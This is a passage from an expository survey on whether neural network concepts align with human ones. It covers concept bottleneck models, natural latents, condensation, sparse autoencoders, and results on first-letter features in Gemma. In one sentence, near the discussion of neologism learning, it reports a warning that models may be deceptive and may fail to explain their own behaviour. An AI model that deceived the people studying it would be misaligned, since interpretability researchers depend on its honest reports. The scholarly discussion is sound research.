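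Testing alignment is also difficult. The full definition requires changing one concept while holding the others fixed, which is easy with computer-generated images but hard with photographs. Each added yes-or-no concept doubles the number of combinations, so 20 concepts have over a million. Marconato and colleagues found that existing measures do not suit human concepts that affect each other.

### Does the model use the concept?

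A unit can satisfy both conditions even if the rest of the model doesn't use it. Freiesleben's two criteria for representing a concept therefore require part of a model both to activate for the concept and to affect the prediction. For example, part of a network represents addition if it activates whenever the network adds and the network cannot solve ordinary addition problems without it.

Freiesleben applied both criteria to units that Network Dissection had matched with concepts. Even the best examples shown overlapped with the human labels by at most 30% (IoU). In a 2018 follow-up by Zhou and colleagues, removing units reduced accuracy on individual classes by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case, but hardly changed overall accuracy.

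Up to 37 units in one network matched "airplane", and Freiesleben infers that removing all of them would probably make little difference to recognising airplanes. This inference may not hold, because if the units can substitute for each other, removing a few would have little effect but removing all of them could have a large one. The evidence counts against single units representing "airplane", but a group of them might.

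A model can also use an aligned concept in a way that no person would. In one of Freiesleben's examples, buying a bird makes an applicant eligible for a loan. The model may count pets exactly as the applicant does, but a person would not think another pet makes someone more creditworthy. Concept alignment lets a person recognise this mistake from the explanation, but doesn't prevent it.

### The Standard Interpretable Model

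*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) requires that a model's concept have the same meaning as a person's and that the model use it. The paper starts from an idealised person, the "bounded formal user", who has a fixed vocabulary, a way to score how well each word applies to any object, and limited time or computing ability.

In this theory, a single score means nothing by itself. If a user rates the size of an apple as 1.3, we learn nothing about what they mean by "size". But if the score goes up whenever someone enlarges the apple, "size" may mean physical size. Barbiero and colleagues therefore define the meaning of a word w as the set of changes t that increase the user's score u_w:

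meaning of w = {t : u_w(z) < u_w(t(z)) for every object z}

The model preserves this meaning if each of these changes also increases its own score, c_w. The amount of the increase doesn't matter, since people can measure the same size in different units.

Taken literally, this definition fails for yes-or-no concepts. An object that already has the highest score cannot score higher, so no change raises the score of every object, and the set of such changes is empty. In practice, Barbiero and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing pairs of objects. If the user considers one apple rounder than another, the model must also rank it as rounder.

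The theory turns these ideas into three constraints:

| Constraint | Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | When the user's score rises, the model's score rises | 1[Δu_w > 0] · γ(Δc_w) = 0 |
| Dependence | The output changes only if a shared concept changes | 1 − ‖Q_cᵀQ_f‖² / rank(∇f) = 0 |
| Tractability | The user can reason about how the output combines the concepts | K(c, f) = 0 |

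In the agreement constraint, Δu_w is the difference between the user's scores for two objects, and Δc_w is the difference between the model's scores for the same objects. The first factor is 1 if the user's score rises and 0 otherwise. The penalty γ is 0 if the model's score rises and positive otherwise.

The dependence constraint compares gradients, which show how the concepts and the output f respond to small changes in the input. The columns of Q_c and Q_f are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the two sets of gradients. Suppose the input consists of redness and texture, and the only shared concept is redness, with the gradient (1, 0). An output with the gradient (3, 0) depends only on redness, so the left side of the formula is 0. An output with the gradient (1, 1) depends equally on redness and texture, so the left side is 0.5.

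The tractability constraint depends on which functions the user can handle. For a user who can reason only about linear functions, K is the second derivative, which is 0 for a straight line. The function f(c) = c² fails the constraint because its second derivative is 2.

### What the three constraints allow

Marconato and colleagues would accept a unit as representing "size" even if its value always falls as size increases, because a person could learn to read it in reverse. Barbiero and colleagues would reject it because its value changes in the opposite direction to size.

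Their theory is less strict in another respect, because the agreement constraint applies only when the user gives two objects different scores. If the user labels things only as red or not red, the model may rank red apples above red balls. The unit that returned 0.95, 0.75 and 0.1 therefore satisfies this constraint. An output of c − 0.85 is positive only for apples and is a linear function of that unit alone. So a model can satisfy all three constraints and still give the explanation "apple, because it is red".

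Finer scores would rule out some of these cases. The unit r + 0.5s puts the four pictures in the table in an acceptable order. But it returns 1.0 for an object with redness 0.5 and size 1, and only 0.6 for one with redness 0.6 and size 0. A user who notices the difference in redness would rank the second object higher.

Barbiero and colleagues prevent leakage in their language models by training the part that computes the output on the correct concept labels instead of the predicted values. Encoding anything else in the concept units therefore would not reduce the training error. The constraints alone would not rule out leakage.

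The emphasis on order has an advantage over ordinary accuracy, because even small errors can reverse a user's ranking. Suppose a user rates two apples 0.50 and 0.52 for roundness. A model that returns 0.52 and 0.50 is off by 0.02 on each apple but gets the order wrong, while one that returns 5 and 6 gets the order right despite much larger errors. In a small experiment with artificial data, Barbiero and colleagues found that the network trained to match the scores had the lowest average error but reversed more pairs than the networks trained or built to preserve order.

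### Is the trade-off with accuracy avoidable?

Restricting a model to shared concepts can only remove information. If Z is the input, C the concepts, Ŷ the prediction and Y the correct answer, then

I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; C) ≤ I(Y; Z)

where I measures how much information one variable contains about another. If two kinds of fruit are both red and round, no model can distinguish them using only "red" and "round".

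Barbiero and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". Their solution is to add a second component, the residual r, which can use anything in the input:

f(z) = F(c(z)) + r(z)

F is trained to predict the answer from concepts alone. The residual learns whatever F gets wrong, but its training doesn't affect F, so switching off the residual leaves the same F that training F alone would have produced. Changing a concept must also affect the full model as much as it affects F.

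Suppose F gives "apple" a score of 1.2 and the residual adds 2.0, for a total of 3.2. If setting "round" to 0 lowers the score from F by 0.5, the total falls to 2.7. The user can predict the effect of changing "round", but no concept explains the 2.0 from the residual.

The test of this design used small language models trained on a corpus of short stories. The ordinary model had 4.2 million parameters. The four concept-based models had between 4.9 and 9.8 million and used 623 concepts. The test measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns more probability to the words that come next in the text.

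The model that used only concepts had more than ten times the perplexity of the ordinary model. Adding a residual closed most of this gap, and the new design did best among the concept-based models. But when the researchers switched off its residual, its perplexity rose to about that of the concepts-only model. The abstract's claim that the new models match ordinary ones is stronger than the results support.

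The new design had a clearer advantage in how much control the concepts gave. With an unrestricted residual, changing a concept affected the next word only about a third as much as in the concepts-only model. The new design roughly doubled that effect. Setting a group of related concepts to 1 instead of 0 more than doubled the probability of words associated with them.

These results support the narrower claim that a model can become more accurate without losing most of the control its concepts provide. They do not show that the trade-off has disappeared, because most of the improvement in perplexity came from the residual. F satisfies the dependence constraint, but the more accurate full model does not, because its output also depends on information outside the shared concepts.

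The same tension appears in Steerling-8B, a larger language model with about 33,000 human-supervised concepts and 101,000 others. Barbiero and colleagues found that about 500 of the supervised concepts accounted for nearly all the directions in which the model's prediction could change. Even 500 is too many for a person to inspect, but when they kept only the 16 most active concepts, the predictions got worse.

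The language-model experiments also had no human user. Software extracted the 623 concepts, so agreement meant matching the software's annotations. The models counted as tractable because their outputs were linear functions of the concepts. But most people in the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues preferred explanations with 32 concepts or fewer, and the theory rules out combinations too long for the user to process.

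Barbiero and colleagues argue that, once the premises about the user are fixed, researchers can test whether a model satisfies them without a user study. This seems right for the dependence constraint, which researchers can compute from the model and its concepts. But the agreement constraint contains the user's scores, which researchers can learn only by asking people or by using labels people have already provided.

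### Labels from vision-language models

Collecting such labels is expensive, so many recent bottleneck models use labels from vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. Some of these, such as CLIP, score how well a phrase like "black wings" matches a picture. With others, the researcher asks whether the concept is present.

Debole and colleagues tested three bottleneck designs that use such labels on three image datasets. They gave each model the list of concepts from the human-labelled dataset, so a different vocabulary could not explain differences from the experts' labels. On some tasks, the labels still differed noticeably from the experts'. The bottleneck models often predicted the right class from poor concepts. For example, a model might wrongly detect a necktie in a photograph and use it to correctly classify the person as a man.

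They measured concept accuracy by AUC, the probability that a random picture with the concept scores higher than a random one without it. For yes-or-no labels, an AUC of 1 is the same as satisfying the agreement constraint, so the leaky unit for "red" would get a perfect score.

They therefore also measured how much each unit mixes concepts. They estimated how useful the unit is for predicting each true concept, then converted each concept's share of that usefulness into a score between 0 and 1. With two concepts, a unit that is useful only for predicting redness scores 1, while one that is 75% about redness and 25% about size scores 0.19. Across the experiments, concept accuracy was not strongly correlated with the other measures of concept quality, so reporting accuracy alone, as most work on these models does, can hide leakage and mixing.

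*Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) found that CLIP often failed to match expert-defined concepts to the right visual features, even when it classified the images well. Adding a few human-labelled examples raised concept accuracy by 29.95% and classification accuracy by 3.84%. The much smaller gain in classification suggests that the models had already been classifying many images correctly without the right concepts.

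Newer models still have this problem. Barbiero and colleagues made increasingly red copies of a picture of a handwritten digit and tested whether three vision-language models could order them by redness. CLIP, Moondream2 and a Qwen model mostly produced different orders, which were often wrong. With Moondream2 and Qwen, swapping the two pictures being compared could change the answer.

But when Barbiero and colleagues used Moondream2's internal vectors to match each picture to the most similar of several reference pictures, they recovered the order exactly. The model had information about redness that its answers did not reflect. This method requires someone to put the reference pictures in the right order first. That was easy here because the researchers had added the red themselves, but for a concept like "bone spur", experts would have to supply the order.

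### Whose concept?

Experts are not a perfect standard either. The labels for the bird photographs were so noisy that Koh and colleagues replaced them with majority votes. A vision-language model that disagrees with one annotator may agree with another. This leads to the general objection that if people disagree about what "red" or "bone spur" means, there is no single human concept for a model to match.

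In both theories, alignment is always relative to a particular user. Marconato and colleagues note that a colour-blind person may not perceive a difference that is present in a picture. In their definition, the variables H belong to one observer. In the Standard Interpretable Model, the user's scores are an input, and different users can judge the same model differently.

Two people may disagree about where orange ends and red begins but still put every shade in the same order from least to most red. Under these definitions, a model that follows this order is aligned with both of them. The two people may still understand the explanation "because it is red" differently, since its meaning also depends on where they draw the line between orange and red.

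Other disagreements are harder to resolve. Barbiero and colleagues allow the user to be a group of people, but a group may not have a consistent order. Suppose three people rank tomatoes A, B and C from most to least red:

| Person | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Ann | A, B, C |
| Ben | B, C, A |
| Cleo | C, A, B |

Three people rank tomatoes A, B and C by redness. By two votes to one, they judge A redder than B, B redder than C, and C redder than A. No set of scores can match all three majority judgements. Averaging the ranks avoids the contradiction but gives all three tomatoes the same score, although nobody judged them equally red.

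Relative alignment is therefore informative only if researchers state whose judgements they used. Existing datasets often make this difficult. Marconato and colleagues point out that the datasets' labels may have familiar names but meanings that differ from the user's.

But perfect agreement may not be necessary. People often communicate without fully agreeing on what their words mean, and Marconato and colleagues suggest that how much misalignment is acceptable depends on the application. Only the concepts that appear in the explanations need to be aligned. A hospital could align "bone spur" with one radiologist's ratings, then measure how often a second radiologist orders the same pairs of x-rays the opposite way.

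## Should we expect models to contain the concepts that people use?

A hospital can align a model's "bone spur" concept with a radiologist's only if the model has a similar concept. There is reason to expect that it will, because people and models learn from the same world, so a concept that helps one of them predict it should help the other too. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) formalize this idea as a theorem in *Natural Latents*.

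Wentworth and Lorell ask when one learner can be certain that another learner's model contains a given concept. They start from a difficulty that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous, that two models can make exactly the same predictions with completely different internal structures. In practice, though, different learners seem to form similar concepts. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before they heard it.

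### Natural latents

In this theory, a concept is a latent variable, meaning a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly. Divide the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ mediates between them if, once we know Λ, neither part tells us anything more about the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

A latent is redundant if we can work it out from either part alone:

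Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A natural latent meets both conditions. Temperature is approximately a natural latent for two separate chunks of a gas in equilibrium. We get almost the same estimate of the temperature from either chunk, and once we know the temperature, examining the molecules in one chunk gives us almost no more information about those in the other.

Many latents meet only one condition. X₁ mediates, because once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it. But X₁ is redundant only if X₂ also determines it. A constant is redundant, but it doesn't explain anything the parts have in common.

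The first theorem is that if Λ mediates between the parts and Λ′ is redundant, then Λ determines Λ′. This is because each part carries the information in Λ′, and all the information the parts share has to pass through Λ.

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the front and hind halves of an animal in a photograph. If you can tell from either half whether the coat is striped, "striped" is redundant. Any latent that accounts for everything the halves have in common must then determine whether the animal is striped. The theorem applies because Λ′ only has to be redundant, even though "striped" is not a natural latent, since the halves also share the width of the stripes and the lighting.

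The second theorem is about translation between two learners, Alice and Bob. It assumes that they divide the observations into the same two parts, assign the same probability to every possible observation, and each have a latent that mediates between the parts. Alice can then be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if her latent is natural.

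The "if" part follows from the first theorem. For the "only if" part, Wentworth and Lorell point out that Bob might use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which makes it redundant. If both learners have natural latents, each latent determines the other.

### A coin's flips in two halves

Few real latents are exactly redundant, so the theorems allow for error. Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. We draw a coin at random, flip it several times, and divide the flips into two halves. The latent is the choice of coin. It mediates exactly, because the flips are independent once we know the coin, but it is only approximately redundant, because we can't be certain which coin it was from either half alone.

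Wentworth and Lorell measure this error by entropy, the uncertainty about the latent, in bits, that remains after someone has seen one half. Before any flips, the uncertainty about the coin is 1 bit. If ε_med is the error in mediation and ε_red the error in redundancy, the first theorem becomes

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

where H(Λ′ | Λ) is the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains for someone who knows Λ. Here Λ′ is the coin, and Λ can be any latent of Bob's that mediates exactly.

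| Flips in each half | Uncertainty about the coin after seeing one half | Most uncertainty that can remain given Bob's latent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 bits | 0.94 bits |
| 3 | 0.14 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 5 | 0.04 bits | 0.09 bits |

With five flips in each half, Bob's latent must nearly determine the coin. With one flip in each half, the theorem guarantees almost nothing.

Wentworth and Lorell's example is a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. Someone flips it 1,000 times, then another 1,000, and records whether heads or tails was more common in each batch. The two results usually match, but on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about one batch's result remain after seeing the other batch, mainly because of coins that are nearly fair. By the theorem, the coin's bias then determines the result to within about 0.12 bits. However, "mostly heads" is not a natural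 latent, because a batch with 900 heads and one with 600 are both mostly heads but lead to different predictions for the next batch.

The guarantee also depends on how the observations are divided into parts. In Wentworth and Lorell's example of 1,000 rolls of a biased die, treating each roll as a separate part gives a poor bound, because the error grows with the number of parts. Dividing the rolls into two groups of 500 gives a much better bound.

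### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable that all the parts share, but people's concepts have different levels of generality. "Animal" helps describe every photograph of an animal, and "zebra" helps describe only some of them. Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of condensation covers many latents at once.

*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the idea with the example of an information desk. Visitors ask one or more questions from a known list, and the answers are in notebooks tagged with the questions they help to answer. For each visitor, a clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of that visitor's questions. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that clerks carry as little text as possible. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, so it is better to put differential equations in a separate notebook tagged for both subjects. The notebooks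 represent the latents, and their lengths represent entropies.

For the bag of coins with five flips in each half, three ways of organising the notebooks give the following results:

| Notebooks | Bits fetched for one half | Bits fetched for both halves |
|---|---|---|
| One for everything | 5.69 | 5.69 |
| One for each half | 3.30 | 6.60 |
| One for the coin, and one for the rest of each half | 3.34 | 5.69 |
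| *Least possible* | *3.30* | *5.69* |

Only the third arrangement does well on both kinds of request. A condensation is perfect if it fetches the least possible amount for every set of questions. The third arrangement fetches 0.04 bits more than the minimum for one half. This excess equals the uncertainty about the coin in the previous table.

Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same questions agree in the sense that a latent and all the more general latents above it form a set that determines, and is determined by, the corresponding set in the other condensation. Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, show that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this. In their main example, 36 points form four clusters in two groups. The centres of the clusters and of the groups are among the latents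 that score well, because even a single point shows fairly accurately where its cluster is.

Demski notes that a perfect condensation is not always possible, even approximately, and that the theory leaves out the computation needed to get an answer from the notebooks. *Research directions in condensation* describes another problem, which is that overlapping latents of similar scale can be hard to separate. In a picture of a tree, for example, one latent might describe the tree's overall shape and another the shape of a branch, but someone who has not looked at the area around the branch may not know the overall shape either.

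The same post gives the example of a random walk, which moves one step up or down at a time. One person might summarise a walk of 100 steps by its position at step 50, then at steps 25 and 75, and so on. Another might start with step 40. Both summaries are reasonable, but no position in one corresponds to a single position in the other. At best, a few positions in one summary nearly determine each position in the other. The post also includes a request for less artificial examples than those worked out so far, such as observations that are each the sum of the rolls of a few biased dice.

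### From the theorems to a trained network

The theorems are about probability distributions, and applying them to a network requires several further assumptions. An image classifier and a person do not assign the same probabilities to pictures, and the classifier may not assign any, because it only has to predict labels. Someone would also have to measure whether a layer's activations mediate between parts of the input.

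Even if the assumptions hold, "is a function of" is a weak relation. The pixels of a photograph also determine whether it shows stripes, but they do not contain the concept "striped" in a usable form. If Bob's latent records all of the first five flips, it nearly determines the coin, even though Bob has no separate variable for the coin. The theorems do not guarantee that a concept corresponds to a neuron, a direction or any other part of a network that a method could find.

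Small errors also matter more for rare concepts. A concept that applies to 1% of inputs has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so a latent that carried no information about the concept would satisfy a bound of 0.09 bits.

Wentworth and Lorell give a reason to expect more than the theorems prove. A natural latent is the smallest summary that accounts for everything two parts have in common, so a system with limited capacity should tend to use it. This is plausible, but experiments are needed to show whether trained networks do so.

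### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers often use sparse autoencoders to look for concepts in language models, where single neurons are hard to interpret. Grindrod (2026) explains in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* that a model encodes more features than a layer has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. As a result, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders address this problem, called polysemanticity.

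A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reproduce a layer's activation vector x after passing it through a much wider layer of units, often tens of thousands or even millions of them:

a = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Da + c

Here a lists the units' activations and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the matrices W and D and the vectors b and c to reduce

|x − x̂|² + λ · (sum of the activations in a)

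The second term penalises activity, so only a few units respond to any one input. Instead of using this penalty, a variant called Top-K sets all but the k largest activations to zero.

Researchers hope each unit will stand for one understandable thing. Grindrod describes a well-known success from 2024, in which Templeton and colleagues found a unit for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude. When they set its activation high, the model produced text only about the bridge, including claims to be the bridge. One example does not show how often units match human concepts. Measuring that requires a definition of a match and a list of concepts to test.

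### Concepts as sets of inputs

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines both a concept and what it means for a model to learn one. It defines a concept as the set C of inputs the concept applies to, because in practice researchers interpret a unit by looking at the inputs that activate it. Each unit i has a set N_i of inputs that activate it, and several units together have a joint region, the set of inputs that activate all of them. A model learns a concept when one of these regions corresponds to C in one of three increasingly strict senses.

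| Sense | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Detection | The region contains all of C, except perhaps a part with probability zero |
| Separation | Among the inputs in the data, the region contains all of C and nothing else |
| Approximation | In the whole activation space, including places where there are no data, the region differs from C by at most a chosen error |

Crabbé and van der Schaar's four animals show the difference. In coordinates (a, b), tigers are at (0, 0), zebras at (2, 2), lions at (2, 0) and cows at (0, 2). Suppose one unit is active when a − b < 1, which covers tigers, zebras and cows, and another when b − a < 1, which covers tigers, zebras and lions. Each unit detects "striped", though anyone who inspected either alone would call it polysemantic. Together they separate "striped", because only tigers and zebras activate both. But the region where both are active is an infinite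 diagonal strip, which poorly approximates two small clusters of striped animals.

Zhang and colleagues prove when each kind of match is possible for the standard autoencoder, where a unit's region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The conditions use the convex hull of a set, the smallest convex region containing it.

- One unit can separate C if and only if the hull of C does not touch the hull of everything else. This fails for the animals, because both hulls are diagonals of the square and they cross at (1, 1).
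- Several units can separate C if and only if the hull of C contains no non-member and no point that non-members come arbitrarily close to. The diagonal from tigers to zebras meets this condition. If horses were at (1, 1), it would not, and no number of units could separate the striped animals.
- Several units can approximate C as closely as desired if and only if C is convex, apart from differences that have probability zero.

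Approximation can also require very many units. For a smooth convex region in r dimensions, the error bound shrinks as m^(−2/(r−1)), where m is the number of units. Doubling the units cuts the bound by 75% in two dimensions but by only 1.4% in 101 dimensions. Language model layers have far more dimensions than that.

Combining units also allows many more concepts than there are units. With 100 units and at most two per concept, there are 100 + 4,950 = 5,050 possible assignments. Many of these may be useless, since the joint region of two units can be empty or match nothing of interest.

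These results all concern what an autoencoder could represent if someone chose its weights freely. Zhang and colleagues tested trained autoencoders on ten image classes and five levels of star rating for restaurant and business reviews, using F1 to measure how well units matched each concept. In the standard autoencoder, a combination of several units matched 13 of the 15 concepts better than any single unit did. For the image class "tench", a kind of fish, combining five units raised F1 from 0.446 to 0.768. But across the standard and Top-K autoencoders, the best match for 12 of the 15 concepts was a single Top-K unit. Whether a Top-K unit is active depends on the other units, so the region where it is active does not have to be convex.

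### Going from a concept to a unit and back

Zhang and colleagues also use formal concept analysis, with inputs as objects and units as attributes. The closure of a human concept C is the smallest region containing C that the trained units can pick out. If the closure equals C, and at least one unit covers all of C, the autoencoder represents the concept exactly. This method cannot distinguish two human concepts that have the same closure.

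They computed closures for artificial clusters of points that overlapped but had no hierarchy. A hierarchy still appeared, in which the region for one cluster contained all of another. The region for an inner cluster covered 92% to 95% of the next cluster out, while the outer cluster's region covered only 70% to 73% of the inner one. An apparent hierarchy of concepts in an autoencoder can therefore come from the shape of its units' regions.

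The same structure causes mislabelling. For each cluster, Zhang and colleagues chose the combination of units that matched it best, then checked which cluster best described that combination. With the standard autoencoder, this was a different cluster 83% of the time for clusters whose region contained another whole cluster, but only 2.5% of the time for the clusters inside them. Searching for the units that best match a concept can therefore give different pairings from searching for the concept that best matches given units, even with the same data.

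### First letters in Gemma-2-2B

Zhang and colleagues ran a test on a real language model, using 36 existing autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a small model with about 2 billion parameters. The concepts were the first letters of tokens, the words and pieces of words the model reads. These concepts have exact extensions and an exact hierarchy, since every token starting with "st" also starts with "s". The test used 168,964 tokens.

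For each concept, Zhang and colleagues looked at the units that were active for at least 70% of the concept's tokens and chose the one that activated on the fewest tokens overall. They then compared that unit's region with the concept. Only about 5% of autoencoder-letter pairs gave a close match. Most regions were too wide. For example, the region for "b" also contained "getBean" and "listBox". The units tended to activate on tokens with the letter in second place, so Zhang and colleagues describe them as detecting roughly "the letter near the start".

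The units matched the hierarchy of human concepts less well. Of 58,104 pairs in which one human concept lies inside another, only 0.8% had units whose regions were strictly nested in the same way. In 39% of pairs, both concepts had the same unit, as with "w" and "wa". In 29%, neither region was properly nested in the other. For instance, "tw" should fall under "t", but its tokens lie in the regions of both "t" and "w", and the "w" region is smaller. Random sets of tokens rarely produced this pattern, so it is unlikely to be an artifact of the measure.

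The mismatch is partial, since 78% to 98% of the tokens or concepts lower in the hierarchy still lay in the region of the letter above them.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the comparison in reverse, starting from pairs of units. When the broader unit was active for fewer than 1% of tokens, 70% of the pairs were sensible hierarchies, such as "Reuters" and "CNN" under news media. So the autoencoders contain hierarchies that people recognise, but not the one the researchers were looking for.

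The 5% figure probably understates what Gemma encodes. The test matched each concept to a single unit, although the study's theory and image results show that combinations of units can match concepts better. An autoencoder is also trained separately from the model, so a concept split across its units may still be easy to read from the layer's original activations, as "fire hydrant" was in the scene classifier of Dalal and colleagues.

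Spelling is also an unusual subject because people define "starts with b" by a strict rule, while most everyday concepts have typical and atypical members. A model that reads whole tokens doesn't receive letters directly, and it may rarely need the first letter to predict the next word. The study's few tests of meaning gave similar results. For example, the days of the week had their own units, but these often lay outside the region for "time". Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they studied mainly one kind of autoencoder and a lexical task, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for concepts like "striped" or for larger models.

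Grindrod discusses the view that a word's meaning consists of its relations to other words. This suggests a different standard, by which two models share a word's meaning to the extent that the word has the same nearest neighbours in both. A model could meet this standard without any unit that matches the set of things the word applies to. However, the standard is easier to meet than one that requires such a unit, and words can be neighbours simply because they appear in similar sentences, as with the apples and berries of Tětková and colleagues.

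### Feature absorption

One reason for a mismatch is what Chanin and colleagues call "feature absorption". For example, a unit that seems to stand for "starts with s" stays inactive for some tokens that start with "s", because a more specific unit responds to them instead.

The penalty on activity encourages this during training. Suppose the activation vector for "short" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "starts with s" and one for the word itself. Two separate units would each need an activation of 1, for a total of 2. A single unit that points halfway between the directions can reproduce the same vector with an activation of about 1.41. This reconstruction is equally good and has a smaller penalty, so the general "starts with s" unit does not activate on "short". Someone who relied on that unit to find words starting with "s" would miss "short".

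Zhang and colleagues found that the units that absorb a concept rarely represent a narrower concept inside it, as the usual account of absorption assumes. In one Top-K autoencoder, the unit for "s" missed 682 tokens that start with "s", and 306 of them activated a unit for the fragment "st". But this unit also responded to "estanding", which does not start with "s", so its region does not lie inside the concept "starts with s". Almost all absorbing units also responded to tokens that don't start with the relevant letter, and these made up about half of their tokens. Many responded to a word and its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "hjem". Zhang and colleagues interpret absorption as an overlap between the model's own concepts, which do not follow the hierarchy of letters.

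The amount of absorption also depends on how many units the researcher allows to be active at once. As Zhang and colleagues raised this number, the share of a narrower unit's tokens that also activated the broader unit rose from 41% to 91% and then 99%. The pair went from absorption to proper nesting, and then the units became so broad that they covered unrelated things. The underlying model was the same throughout, so a concept's absence from an autoencoder is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

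### Concepts that have no name yet

English has no word for "the letter near the start", but the concept is easy to understand. The same was true of some other combinations of units in Gemma. For example, the overlap between a unit for forms of "add" and one for verbs about sorting contained "add", "insert" and "delete", which a programmer might recognise as ways to edit a list. Zhang and colleagues found short rules that fitted well for 31% of such overlaps. Others seemed to mean nothing, even when the two units were active together 18 times as often as expected.

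According to Zhang and colleagues, John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in 2025 that machines have concepts that people have no words for, and they responded by adding words. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) describes this method, called neologism learning, which gives the language model a new word for a concept that differs slightly from the nearest human one. For example, a new word might stand for what the model treats as a good answer, as opposed to what people mean by "good". A person can then use the word in conversation with the model and ask about it.

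Kim, Hewitt and colleagues define a machine concept as a property whose value some function of the machine determines for any input or input-output pair. Examples include "the model refuses to answer", "neuron 1383 fires", and a chess strategy that no human player knows. Anyone can run the function to determine exactly what falls under the concept, but the definition places no limit on how strange the concept may be.

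To test whether a person understands a concept, we can have them study it, perhaps by talking to the model, and then predict its value for new inputs. The share of correct predictions measures how well they understand it. If nobody can compute the concept's value directly, the test has to be indirect, such as checking whether a chess player's rating improves after they learn a strategy.

The result of a prediction test depends heavily on the new inputs. In the letter study, a written rule for the "b" unit scored 0.93 on tokens set aside for testing but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. Adding more non-members to the test can cause a drop of this size by itself. Suppose a rule accepts 93 of 100 members and wrongly accepts 7% of non-members. Its F1 is 0.93 with 100 non-members but 0.56 with 2,000, because it then wrongly accepts 140 of them. A person who learned this rule would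 seem to understand the concept in the first test but not in the second.

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues admit that the line between human and machine concepts is blurred, because people train and prompt the model and so partly shape its concept of a good answer. They also warn that models often cannot explain their own behaviour, and that learning through conversation is less suitable when a model may be deceptive. Having a person predict the model's behaviour at least tests their understanding against what the model does, regardless of how the model has explained it.

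Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are more optimistic. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise to new data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that networks often rely on concepts that are not obvious to people, so the principle covers any concept that people could understand, including those that nobody understands today. A companion paper by Ayonrinde proposes ways to teach people machine concepts.

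The Gemma results count against the expectation that a model's units will match concepts people already have. They provide much less evidence about whether people could learn the concepts that the units do match, and "the letter near the start" is one that people could easily learn.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi present their principle as a conjecture, and argue that researchers cannot understand networks through their internal mechanisms unless it is true. This argument gives researchers a reason to hope the conjecture is true, but no evidence that it is. The conjecture is also hard to refute, because a failure to understand a concept might only mean that nobody has found the right explanation yet. Researchers can test the claim for a particular concept once they choose who has to learn the concept, how long the learners may take and which new examples the learners must get right.

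## Which formally defined concepts do people understand?

Psychologists were testing how people learn exactly defined concepts long before anyone wanted to explain a neural network. Tests of understanding can measure whether people prefer an explanation, whether they can apply its concepts, or whether they can predict the model's output, and a good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on another. For example, suppose a network labels photographs "zebra" because of the grass in the background, and a method explains the network's predictions by "striped". People may like this explanation and sort new pictures into striped and not striped without a mistake. But if they use it to predict the network's label for a zebra on a beach, they will probably be wrong.

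### The shortest formula for a concept

Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, studied concepts built from yes-or-no features. He measured a concept's complexity by the number of literals in the shortest logical formula that defines it, where a literal is one mention of a feature or its negation.

Take three features: striped (a), large (b) and red (c). In Feldman's notation, ab means "a and b", a + b means "a or b", and a′ means "not a". The features allow eight kinds of object, and an easy concept covers the four striped ones. Listing all four takes 12 literals, but the list shrinks to one:

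abc + abc′ + ab′c + ab′c′ = ab + ab′ = a

A hard concept covers the objects that have exactly two of the features or none of them. This list also starts with 12 literals, but it only shrinks to 10:

abc′ + ab′c + a′bc + a′b′c′ = a(bc′ + b′c) + a′(bc + b′c′)

To apply this concept, a person has to check all three features of every object, because changing any one of them changes the answer.

In 1961, Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins sorted all concepts with three features and four members into six types. People found type I easiest and type II next easiest. Types III, IV and V were about equally hard, and type VI was the hardest. Feldman gave the six types lengths of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which match this order.

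However, the formulas for types III and IV are not the shortest possible. Feldman used approximate techniques because finding the shortest formula is computationally intractable in general.

| Type | Feldman's formula | Length | Shorter formula | Similar objects in the same category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | a′ | 1 | – | 2 |
| II | ab + a′b′ | 4 | – | 1 |
| III | a′(bc)′ + ab′c | 6 | a′c′ + b′c (4) | 1.5 |
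| IV | a′(bc)′ + ab′c′ | 6 | a′(b′ + c′) + b′c′ (5) | 1.5 |
| V | a′(bc)′ + abc | 6 | – | 1 |
| VI | a(b′c + bc′) + a′(b′c′ + bc) | 10 | – | 0 |

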